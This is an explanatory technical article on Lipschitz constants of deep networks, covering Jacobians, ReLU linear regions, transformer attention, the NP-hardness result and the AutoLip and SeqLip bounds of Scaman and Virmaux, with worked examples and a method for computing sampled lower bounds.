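# Lipschitz constants of deep networks as a measure of sensitivity, and the lower bounds of Scaman and Virmaux

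## What the Lipschitz constant of a network measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 4, moving any input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.4. A trained network is a function from inputs (such as the pixel values of an image) to outputs (such as a score for each class), so its Lipschitz constant limits how much a small disturbance of the input can change the scores.

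Formally, a function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous over a domain if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$ in that domain. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $L$. It depends on the domain, which might be every conceivable vector or only images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and on how one measures distance, so a change of norm or of units changes the number. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, take the whole input space as the domain and Euclidean length on both sides. They also proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two layers, which is why the published figures for large networks are bounds or estimates.

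### A network with one input

Consider a small network with a single input $x$ between 0 and 10:

$$f(x) = 0.5\,r(x) + 3.5\,r(x-4) - 3\,r(x-5), \qquad r(z)=\max(0,z).$$

The function $r$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common nonlinear function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Up to $x=4$ only the first term is active, and the slope is 0.5. Between 4 and 5 the second term is also active, and the slope is 4. Beyond 5 the third term reduces the slope to 1.

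The global Lipschitz constant is 4, the slope of the steepest stretch. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity restricted to a neighbourhood of one input. Within distance 1 of $x=2$, it is 0.5. Around $x=3.5$, it is 0.5 within distance 0.2 but 4 within distance 1, because the wider neighbourhood extends past the kink at $x=4$. Some papers, such as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023), shrink the neighbourhood to a point and use the slope at the input itself. The average slope, with inputs spread evenly over the domain, is $(4\times0.5 + 1\times4 + 5\times1)/10 = 1.1$.

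So one could report a "sensitivity" of 4, 0.5 or 1.1 for the same function, and none of these would be a mistake.

### Layers, logits and the Jacobian

Larger networks stack many layers, each of which typically multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a ReLU or similar function to each entry. In a classifier, the last layer usually omits this function and outputs logits, raw scores of which the highest decides the predicted class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A network's Lipschitz constant depends on which of these two outputs it refers to. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the network's constant for probabilities is at most half its constant for logits.

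For a network with many inputs and outputs, the slope at an input $x$ becomes a matrix, the Jacobian $J(x)$, which holds the partial derivative of every output with respect to every input value. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) gives the size of this matrix as 1,000 by 150,528 for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A tiny change $v$ in the input changes the output by roughly $J(x)\,v$. The spectral norm of the Jacobian, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. For the one-input network above, the spectral norm is the absolute value of the slope.

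What connects the Jacobian to the Lipschitz constant is a result that Scaman and Virmaux cite as Rademacher's theorem. A Lipschitz continuous function has a Jacobian almost everywhere, meaning at all inputs except a set of zero volume, and

$$L(f) = \sup_x \|J(x)\|_2 ,$$

where the supremum is the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if they never attain one.

At any input, a tiny step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by the spectral norm times the length of the step, so $L$ cannot be smaller than any of these norms. It also need not be larger than their supremum if the straight line from $x$ to $y$ stays inside the domain, because the change in output along that line is the sum of small changes, each at most the supremum times the length of its step. Luo and colleagues therefore require a convex domain. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, a function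 could have a small slope everywhere and still take very different values at two tips that nearly touch. Castin and colleagues state the equality for any open connected set, which this example contradicts. Lower bounds still hold, since a Jacobian norm at an interior point can never exceed $L$, whatever the shape of the domain.

### Why a ReLU network has only finitely many slopes

At any given input, each ReLU in a network is either on or off. Hold that pattern fixed and every ReLU just multiplies by 1 or by 0, so the whole network collapses into a single linear map plus a constant. With two hidden layers the Jacobian is

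$$J = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 ,$$

where the $W$s are the weight matrices and the $D$s are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that record the pattern. Every input with the same pattern has the same Jacobian. The set of such inputs is a linear region.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Where $y > x > 0$, the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off. Multiplying out the matrices gives an output of $-x$, so the Jacobian there is $(-1, 0)$. Elsewhere the network computes $-y$ or 0. Its Lipschitz constant over the whole plane is therefore 1, while the local constant well inside the region where the output is 0 is 0. The number of regions depends on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues collect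 six definitions from the literature, which give this network between three and seven regions. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on that choice, because it is the largest spectral norm among the Jacobians that occur. However, the list of Jacobians can be long, and even with one hidden layer, counting the regions exactly is intractable under standard assumptions.

The Jacobian does not exist on the borders between regions. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, handle these points by considering all the Jacobians that occur arbitrarily close by, so one can ignore the borders when computing the constant, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out. Software may still compute the wrong slope there. For example, the identity function can be written as $2x - r(x) + r(-x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library sets the slope of a ReLU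 at zero to 0 and so returns 2 at $x=0$. A supposed lower bound computed at that point would be twice the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis proved that automatic differentiation avoids this error for all networks except a set of zero volume in the space of weights. Pruned networks, which have some weights set to exactly zero, also lie in a set of zero volume, so the guarantee does not automatically cover them.

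### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the worst case

Suppose someone computes the slope of the one-input network at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 and keeps the largest value. The result is 1, but the true constant is 4. The largest Jacobian norm on a finite set of inputs is called a sampled lower bound, and it can be too low but not too high. Ten inputs drawn at random from the domain would all miss the steep stretch about a third of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

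An upper bound can err only by being too large. The simplest is the product bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a linear layer that constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and for a ReLU it is 1. In the one-input network, the hidden layer contributes $\sqrt{3}$ and the output layer $\sqrt{21.5}$, so the bound is about 8.0, twice the true constant. The product bound assumes that the output each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most, which doesn't happen for any input to this network.

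A large lower bound proves that the network is steep somewhere, but a small one proves very little. Upper bounds are informative when they are small. Scaman and Virmaux consider upper bounds more valuable because only they guarantee a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes. That is right if the aim is a guarantee, but an upper bound of 8.0 when the true constant is 4 could mislead anyone comparing two models.

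Even the exact constant does not measure how often the worst case occurs. In the example, the constant is 4 whether the steep stretch is 1 unit wide or a thousandth of a unit. An average Jacobian norm does depend on this width, and Khromov and Singh tracked one alongside the maximum. But they warn that the average can be far below the maximum and cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant on its own.

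The constant also does not show whether the worst case changes a decision. Let $f(x)$ be the logit of class A, and let class B have a fixed logit of 8. The prediction switches at $x=7$, where the slope is 1. Between $x=4$ and $x=5$, the logit of A rises from 2 to 6, but the prediction remains B. If the logit of B were 4 instead, the prediction would switch at $x=4.5$, in the middle of the steep stretch, and the Lipschitz constant would be the same. Trained classifiers may be more like the second case. In a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, Khromov and Singh found the steepest change near the decision boundary. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one small network trained to fit overlapping classes perfectly.

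### When there is no finite constant

Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the examples $e^x$, which gets steeper without limit as $x$ grows, and $\sqrt{|x|}$, which does so as $x$ approaches zero. A ReLU network of the kind above always has a finite constant, because it has finitely many regions. The important exception among networks is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which need not have a finite constant.

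A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its central operation, dot-product self-attention, linearly transforms the vectors and replaces each one with a weighted average of the results. To compute the weights, it applies other linear transformations to the vectors, takes dot products between the transformed vectors, and passes these through a softmax. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

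An example with three tokens shows why. The tokens are the single numbers 0, $r$ and $-r$, and all learned weights equal 1. The first token's dot product with every token is 0, so it averages the three equally and its output is 0. Increasing it slightly shifts the averaging weight from $-r$ towards $r$, which changes the output at a rate of $(1+2r^2)/3$. This rate is 1 for $r=1$, 67 for $r=10$ and about 6,667 for $r=100$. Since $r$ can be arbitrarily large, no $L$ is large enough.

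Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded domain, but the constant depends on the bounds. In practice, transformers bound the inputs to attention with a normalization layer that rescales each token's vector. Castin and colleagues showed that for bounded inputs, the constant grows at most like the square root of the sequence length. They measured slower growth, roughly the fourth root of the length, on real text in the older language models BERT and GPT-2, though they could construct inputs that reached the square root. Because the constant can grow with length, a value for short texts may be too low for long ones.

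Recent work accepts the theorem and restricts the domain. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses local constants because no global one exists. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) assumes bounded inputs and treats this as a minor restriction because the actual input space is finite. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses a rescaled form of attention that has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but only for inputs of unit norm.

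The preprint *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) considers a whole layer of the common type that normalizes before attention. Normalization limits the size of the vectors that attention receives, however large the incoming vectors are, and its own Lipschitz constant is at most $\gamma/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\gamma$ is the largest learned scale and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The whole layer therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. This seems to contradict Khromov and Singh, who reported only lower bounds for a vision transformer on the grounds that no theoretical upper bound exists.

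The finite bound is not very useful, however. With $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, a common setting, each normalization contributes a factor of about 316. Even if the other parts of the layer had constants of 1, Emadi's formula would give about 100,000 per layer, or $10^{60}$ for twelve layers. Normalization is that steep only for vectors whose entries are nearly all equal, which ordinary text presumably never produces. For comparing transformers, the useful constants are still those on a stated, restricted domain.

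### Adversarial examples and pruning

Much of the interest in Lipschitz constants comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them. The alteration to an image can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker who has the network can compute which change of the input raises a wrong class's logit fastest, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. Random noise of the same size usually changes the output far less, because most of it falls in directions that the Jacobian hardly stretches. The attacker also benefits from the large number of input values, since changing each of 150,528 pixel values by 0.01 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 3.9. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits the change in the output to at most $L$ times the distance moved, however the attacker finds the alteration. Whether the prediction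 changes also depends on how far the highest logit was above the others.

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting a share of its weights to zero, most simply those with the smallest absolute values. Further training then usually recovers some of the lost accuracy. The share of zeros is called the sparsity, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. The network before pruning is called the dense model. Engineers prune to save memory and computation, but deleting a weight also changes the Jacobians, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Deleting the smallest weight of the one-input network, the 0.5, changes the slopes to 0, 3.5 and 0.5, so the Lipschitz constant drops from 4 to 3.5. Deleting the $-3$ instead changes the slopes to 0.5, 4 and 4. The Lipschitz constant is still 4, but the local constant near $x=8$ rises from 1 to 4 and the average slope rises from 1.1 to 2.6.

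## What Scaman and Virmaux proved and computed

Scaman and Virmaux introduced two algorithms, AutoLip and SeqLip, that compute upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Their paper also gives lower bounds for comparison, in table columns headed "Dataset", "Annealing" and "Grid Search". A number credited to the paper could be either kind of bound, so it matters which column it came from. For one small ten-layer network, the paper gives seven figures, ranging from 5.77 to 7,343,800. The conference proceedings list Virmaux first, so "Virmaux and Scaman" refers to the same paper.

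### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

The NP-hardness theorem is about networks with one hidden layer, $f(x)=M_2\,r(M_1x)$, where $r$ applies the ReLU to each entry. Given the two matrices and a number $\ell$, the task is to decide whether $L(f)\le\ell$. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely, no algorithm can do this for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

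To see where the difficulty comes from, take a network with one output that simply adds up its $n$ hidden neurons. Let $w_i$ be the weight vector of neuron $i$, and let its gate $\sigma_i$ be 1 if its ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. An open gate adds $w_i$ to the gradient and a closed one adds nothing, so the squared length of the gradient is

$$\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i w_i\Big\|^2=\sigma^\top H\sigma,\qquad H_{ij}=w_i^\top w_j .$$

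Finding the Lipschitz constant then means choosing the subset of weight vectors with the longest sum. For $w_1=(3,0)$ and $w_2=(-1,2)$, $w_1$ alone has length 3, $w_2$ alone has length 2.24, and their sum has length 2.83, so the best choice is to keep $w_1$ and leave the second gate closed. Whether a vector lengthens the sum depends on which others are already in it, so one can't decide each gate separately. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and 300 have about $2\times10^{90}$.

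Maximizing $\sigma^\top H\sigma$ over the hypercube of all $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1 is known to be NP-hard. The function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every gate is either 0 or 1. The proof also requires every pattern of gates to occur at some input. Scaman and Virmaux ensure this by taking $H$ to have full rank, which makes the weight vectors linearly independent, so that any choice of signs for the neurons is achieved at some input. A fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore solve the hypercube problem.

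The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show that the Lipschitz constant of any particular trained network is hard to compute. One conference reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux found the theorem less interesting than SeqLip for that reason. But later work has ruled out several ways around it.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly gets much harder as the number of inputs $d$ grows. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that for two-layer networks the running time must grow roughly like $n^d$, about as long as it takes to list all linear regions. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger relative of P ≠ NP. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, extended this result to networks whose output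 weights are all positive, for Euclidean distance and most related norms. An exact computation may be practical for two or three inputs, but hardly for the 784 pixels of a small image.

Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis proved this for two non-Euclidean norms, and Froese and colleagues use the following argument for three-layer networks. Deciding whether a two-layer network $g$ ever has a positive output is NP-hard. Applying one more ReLU to the output of $g$ gives a three-layer network. If $g$ is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Otherwise its constant is positive. An estimate guaranteed to be within some factor of the true constant, however large, would be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether $g$ is ever positive. Unless P = NP, no fast upper bound for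 networks of three or more layers can be guaranteed to stay within some factor of the true constant.

### AutoLip

AutoLip goes through a network's computation one operation at a time. For each intermediate value $\theta_k$ it keeps a bound $L_k$ on how fast that value can change with the input. The input itself has a bound of 1, and every later bound follows from the earlier ones:

$$L_k=\sum_{i<k}\Big(\max\Big\|\frac{\partial\theta_k}{\partial\theta_i}\Big\|_2\Big)L_i .$$

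Scaman and Virmaux give the example $f(x)=\ln(1+e^{x/2})+|x/2-\omega\sin x|$, where $\omega$ is a positive constant. The Lipschitz constant of $x/2$ is 1/2 and that of $\sin x$ is 1, so $x/2-\omega\sin x$ has a Lipschitz bound of $1/2+\omega$. Taking the absolute value leaves this bound unchanged. The slope of $\ln(1+e^z)$ is never above 1, so the first term of $f$ has a bound of 1/2. Adding the two bounds gives $1+\omega$. This happens to be the true constant, because for large $x$ there are points where all the slopes are at or near their steepest and their contributions have the same sign.

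The bounds cannot cancel, so AutoLip would give $x-x$ a bound of 2 instead of 0. In a plain network, where each layer depends only on the one before, the sum has a single term and AutoLip reduces to the product bound, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms. AutoLip extends that older bound to networks with branches, although Scaman and Virmaux tested it only on plain ones.

Computing the spectral norms takes some care because the matrix $M$ of a convolutional layer (one that slides the same small set of weights across an image) can be very large. The first layer of the image classifiers in the paper has 800 weights, not counting the constants, but its matrix is 4,608 by 784. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing out the matrix by using the power method, which starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $M^\top Mv$, rescaled to length 1, so that $v$ turns towards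 the direction that $M$ stretches most. They get $M^\top Mv$ by differentiating $\tfrac12\|f(v)-f(0)\|^2$, where $f$ is the layer. Standard software does this automatically. The method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping too early can make the product of the norms slightly too small to be an upper bound.

### SeqLip

AutoLip ignores the gates, which enter the Jacobian as diagonal matrices between the weight matrices. SeqLip keeps them, but allows each one to take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the input and of the other gates. For a plain network with $K$ weight matrices, this gives

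$$L(f)\le\max_{\sigma}\big\|M_K\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{K-1})\cdots\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1)\,M_1\big\|_2 .$$

This is a valid upper bound, since the patterns that occur are among those allowed. But the maximum is hard to find. Nine layers of 20 gates have about $1.5\times10^{54}$ patterns.

SeqLip therefore breaks the problem into one piece per ReLU layer, using the singular value decomposition $M=U\Sigma V^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which does all the stretching. For a matrix in the middle of the network, half of the stretching (in the sense of a square root) goes to the ReLU layer before it and half to the one after it. With three matrices, the bound is

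$$\max_{\sigma_1}\big\|\Sigma_2^{1/2}V_2^\top\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1)U_1\Sigma_1\big\|_2\;\times\;\max_{\sigma_2}\big\|\Sigma_3V_3^\top\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_2)U_2\Sigma_2^{1/2}\big\|_2 .$$

Each factor is at most the product of the largest singular values in it, so SeqLip never exceeds AutoLip.

For layers of up to 20 neurons, Scaman and Virmaux can try every pattern of open and closed gates. For wider layers they use Greedy SeqLip, which searches by gradient ascent, and for very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. Both shortcuts can only lower the result. Because an upper bound requires the true maximum, the result could in principle fall below the Lipschitz constant, so the figures for large networks are only approximate upper bounds. Where they could check the greedy search, they found it was off by at most 1%, but they report no such check of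 the truncation to 200 singular values.

Jordan and Dimakis classify SeqLip as a heuristic rather than an upper bound. On small networks where they could compute the exact constant, SeqLip was too high by 120% for handwritten digits and by 99% for synthetic data, while the product bound was too high by 213% and 997%. They used a non-Euclidean norm and restricted the domain, so SeqLip's error is probably smaller in its intended setting.

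### Gates that never open together

Two networks with one input and two hidden neurons show what one gains by freeing the gates, and what can go wrong.

The first is $r(x)+r(-x)$, which equals $|x|$. Its weight matrices are $(1,-1)^\top$ and $(1,1)$, each with a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so AutoLip gives 2. With free gates, the slope is $\sigma_1-\sigma_2$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, so SeqLip gives 1, the true constant.

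Changing the plus to a minus gives the network $r(x)-r(-x)$, which equals $x$, so its true constant is again 1. AutoLip still gives 2. SeqLip also gives 2, because with free gates the slope is $\sigma_1+\sigma_2$, which reaches 2 when both gates are open. But no input opens both gates, since the first is open only for positive $x$ and the second only for negative $x$.

In either network, having both gates open is an infeasible activation pattern. Allowing it does not inflate the constant for $|x|$, because the two slopes cancel. Das and colleagues show that free gates give the exact constant for every two-layer network with a single output and only positive output weights. A short argument proves this for Euclidean length. Scale each $w_i$ so that the output weights are 1, and let $v$ be the longest sum of weight vectors that any choice of gates can produce. For an input very far out in the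 direction of $v$, the open gates are those with $w_i^\top v>0$, and the sum of their weight vectors reaches at least as far along $v$ as $v$ itself does. So a pattern that really occurs gives a gradient at least as long as $v$. The argument fails if a neuron has a negative output weight, because that neuron adds to the slope along $v$ only when $w_i^\top v$ is negative, and its gate is then closed.

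SeqLip can be exact even when a network has a negative weight. For the one-input network from the previous section, $0.5\,r(x)+3.5\,r(x-4)-3\,r(x-5)$, it gives the true Lipschitz constant, 4, because the first two gates are open and the third is closed when $x$ is between 4 and 5. If the third neuron switched on at $x=3$ instead, this combination would never occur. The slopes would be 0.5, −2.5 and 1, and the Lipschitz constant would fall to 2.5. SeqLip would still give 4 and AutoLip would still give about 8.0, because neither uses the biases, which determine where each neuron switches on.

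When a layer has many more neurons than the network has inputs, most on/off patterns cannot occur. If the network has two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a line. Twenty neurons therefore divide the plane into at most 211 pieces, each with one pattern, but SeqLip allows all 1,048,576 patterns.

In deeper networks, SeqLip can also be too high because it treats each ReLU layer separately. For example, a network with two inputs and the weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the identity, and $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ doubles each positive input, so its Lipschitz constant is 2, and all its gates can be open at once. SeqLip has one factor of 2 because the first matrix doubles the first input, and another because the last matrix doubles the second. Their product is 4, the same as AutoLip, although the network doubles each positive input only once.

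### The factor of 1/π

To estimate how much SeqLip can improve on AutoLip, Scaman and Virmaux consider an idealized network in which one singular value of each matrix is far larger than the rest. Each matrix then effectively responds to one direction, $v$, and sends its output in one direction, $u$. What matters at a ReLU layer is how well the $u$ of the matrix before it lines up with the $v$ of the matrix after it, once the gates have removed some entries. AutoLip assumes perfect alignment, which would give a factor of 1. SeqLip gives

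$$\max_\sigma\Big|\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i\Big| .$$

The best choice opens the gates where $u_iv_i$ is positive and closes the rest, or the reverse. If $u$ and $v$ are independent random unit vectors with many entries, this maximum approaches $1/\pi\approx0.32$. Up to a common scale, the entries of each vector behave like independent standard normal numbers, so the average of $|u_i|\,|v_i|$ is $2/\pi$, and the positive products account for half of it. Each ReLU layer would therefore make SeqLip smaller relative to AutoLip by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so its SeqLip would be $\pi^4\approx97$ times smaller than its AutoLip.

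Trained networks may not satisfy these assumptions, because training could align the singular vectors of neighbouring layers and the second singular value is often not negligible. The paper's general theorem includes the ratio of the second singular value to the first. If that ratio is 0.1 in both neighbouring matrices, the guaranteed factor per layer rises from 0.32 to about 0.54, and if it is 0.5, the theorem guarantees no improvement. In an experiment on artificial weight matrices with 100 neurons per layer, random singular vectors and small ratios, SeqLip followed the $1/\pi$ prediction.

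The improvement in trained networks was far smaller than predicted. For networks with ten weight matrices, the predicted improvement is a factor of $\pi^9$, or about 30,000. The largest that Scaman and Virmaux measured was 7.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.8 per ReLU layer. The factor per layer can also be smaller than $1/\pi$, since $u$ and $v$ could have their large entries in different places, which would make it close to 0. The random setting is therefore not a strict limit, although Scaman and Virmaux describe it as the best improvement one can hope for. The factor $1/\pi$ compares two upper bounds, so it does not show how far either of them is from the true constant.

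### Results on networks with two inputs

For a network with only two inputs, computing the Jacobian norm on a fine grid gives a value close to the true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux generated 15,000 data points from a random smooth function (a sample from a Gaussian process) and trained ReLU networks of four depths to fit it, with 20 neurons per layer. The Frobenius column below gives the cruder product bound, which replaces each matrix's spectral norm with the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

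| Layers | Frobenius (upper) | AutoLip (upper) | SeqLip (upper) | Dataset (lower) | Annealing (lower) | Grid search (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648.2 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 4.36 | 4.55 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 4,283.1 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 6.77 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 5.4 | 5.27 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248.2 | 2,463.44 | 10.04 | 5.77 | 17.1 |

The paper does not define the Dataset column, but it is presumably the sampled lower bound on the data points. Simulated annealing is a random search over inputs that accepts any step that increases the norm and also accepts steps that decrease it, but less and less often. Scaman and Virmaux treat the grid search result as the true constant for practical purposes. That is plausible, and no other lower bound exceeds it in any row, but a grid can miss a small steep region between its points or outside the area it covers.

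If the grid values are roughly right, the upper bounds get much worse with depth. AutoLip is about 5 times too high for four layers and over 1,100 times too high for ten, while SeqLip is about 3 times too high for four and 144 times for ten. The deepest network is 583 times as sensitive as the shallowest when measured by AutoLip, but only 2.6 times as sensitive by grid search.

The dataset values are much closer, at 59% to 95% of the grid value. This is only partly encouraging for sampled lower bounds, because 15,000 points can cover the relevant part of a plane quite densely, but similar coverage is impossible with hundreds of input dimensions.

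Although annealing is a more elaborate search, it gave a worse lower bound than using the data points in three of the four networks, and for ten layers it found only a third of the grid value. Scaman and Virmaux suspect that it got stuck in local maxima. A small step usually stays within one linear region, where the norm is constant, so it gives no information about which direction to search.

### Results on image classifiers

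Scaman and Virmaux also trained convolutional networks of four depths on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The networks have 784 inputs, which makes a grid search impossible. For SeqLip, they used the greedy version with 200 singular values per layer.

| Layers | AutoLip (upper) | Greedy SeqLip (approximate upper) | Dataset (lower) | Annealing (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
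| 4 | 174 | 86 | 12.64 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790.1 | 335 | 16.79 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 31.22 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 38.26 | 107.8 |

Here annealing always gave a higher lower bound than the dataset did. For ten layers it gave 107.8, against 38.26 from the dataset, a factor of 2.8. Annealing can try any 784 numbers as input, so the inputs it finds need not look like digits. The higher figure is the better lower bound on the constant over the whole input space, but the dataset's figure may be more relevant to someone who cares about real images. One reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux's paper questioned whether real data ever come close to the worst case.

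For the ten-layer network, the true constant could be anywhere between 107.8 and 4.5 million, a range of more than four orders of magnitude. Replacing AutoLip with SeqLip lowers the upper bound by a factor of 5.5, if the approximation is accurate. The experiments with two inputs suggest that the true constant is much nearer the lower bound, though Scaman and Virmaux think only that the annealing values are probably too low. But the two-input networks had 20 neurons per layer, and their results may not hold for convolutional networks with hundreds or thousands.

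For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, AutoLip gives $3.62\times10^7$ and the truncated Greedy SeqLip gives $5.45\times10^6$. The paper reports no lower bound for AlexNet, so readers cannot judge from it how loose these values are. Scaman and Virmaux call the AutoLip value "probably well above the true Lipschitz constant", but in their conclusion they leave open whether such bounds are close to the true value or far too high.

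## How to compute a lower bound

Computing a sampled lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm on a finite set of inputs, takes five steps:

1. Fix the output, the norms and the domain.
2. Put the network in evaluation mode.
3. Choose inputs from the domain.
4. Compute the norm of the Jacobian at each input.
5. Keep the largest norm and the input that attains it.

A poor choice of inputs can only make the result too low, but mistakes in the other steps can also make it too high, in which case it is not a lower bound.

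### Output, norm, domain and mode

For a classifier, the output is usually the vector of logits. However, the fully connected networks of Khromov and Singh also apply a ReLU to the last layer, so a class with a negative score contributes nothing to the Jacobian.

If Euclidean length measures changes in both the input and the output, the right norm for the Jacobian is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is easier to compute and equals the spectral norm when there is a single output. With several outputs it can be larger, by a factor of up to $\sqrt{10}$ for ten outputs, so the largest Frobenius norm on a set of inputs is not a valid lower bound. If the change in an image is instead measured by the largest change in any pixel, the matching norm for a single output is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which Jordan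 and Dimakis compute for that case.

Specifying the domain includes specifying its units, because the norm depends on them. Khromov and Singh normalized ImageNet photographs by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. A norm of 100 with respect to these normalized values is equivalent to about 440 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and about 1.7 for pixel values between 0 and 255.

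Evaluation mode matters because two common kinds of layer behave differently during training. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and batch normalization rescales each activation using the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on chance or on the other images in the batch. Evaluation mode switches dropout off and makes batch normalization use stored averages, so the network is a fixed function of its input.

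### The norm at one input

The direct method builds the whole Jacobian and computes its singular values. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so a classifier with ten classes needs ten passes. The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the 10 by 10 matrix $JJ^\top$, which takes almost no time to compute. For ImageNet, the method needs 1,000 passes per image and produces a matrix of about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes in single precision. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) reports that the Jacobians of a convolutional network for ten samples took up 16 gigabytes.

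Power iteration, the power method that Scaman and Virmaux used for single layers, avoids building the matrix. From a random direction $v$ of length 1, each round computes

$$u = Jv,\qquad \text{estimate}=\|u\|,\qquad w=J^\top u,\qquad v\leftarrow w/\|w\| .$$

For the matrix

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

and the starting direction $(1,0)$, the first three rounds are:

| Round | $v$ | $Jv$ | Estimate |
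|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.343, 6.247) | 6.67 |
| 3 | (0.716, 0.698) | (2.147, 6.355) | 6.708 |

The spectral norm is $\sqrt{45}\approx6.708$. The estimates rise towards it because $J^\top J$ multiplies the direction $(1,1)$ by 45 but the direction $(1,-1)$ by only 5. The starting vector is an equal mixture of the two, and each round divides the $(1,-1)$ component by nine relative to the $(1,1)$ component. If the two largest singular values are close, $v$ converges slowly, but the estimate is still good because $J$ stretches both directions by nearly the same amount. Starting exactly at $(1,-1)$ would leave the estimate at $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, but a random start is practically certain to avoid this.

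Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound, even if the only estimate is the 5 from the first round. Every estimate is the factor by which $J$ stretches one direction, the spectral norm is the largest such factor, and the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the spectral norm. On a real network, however, the first estimate tends to be very low. $J$ typically stretches a random direction in 150,528 dimensions by only 1/388 of the Frobenius norm, because most of that direction lies along directions that don't affect the output. The second round removes those components.

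Each round needs the products $Jv$ and $J^\top u$, but not $J$ itself. In a ReLU network, *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) gets $Jv$ by passing $v$ forward through the layers with the biases removed and every gate held at its setting for the input $x$. Passing $u$ backwards through the same layers gives $J^\top u$. Standard software computes the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$ by forward-mode automatic differentiation and the vector-Jacobian product $J^\top u$ by backpropagation. If forward mode is missing, backpropagation is enough, as *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) points out. Since $J^\top u$ is linear in $u$, the gradient of $v^\top J^\top u$ with respect to $u$ is $Jv$. *Robust learning with implicit residual networks* (2019) replaces the second product with a gradient, since half the gradient of $\|Jv\|^2$ with respect to $v$ is $J^\top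 Jv$.

The routine that Scaman and Virmaux give for single layers does not work for a whole network. It uses $f(v)-f(0)$ in place of $Jv$. The two are equal for a linear layer with constants added, but for a deep network $f(v)-f(0)$ is the difference between the outputs at two distant inputs, and does not measure the Jacobian at $x$.

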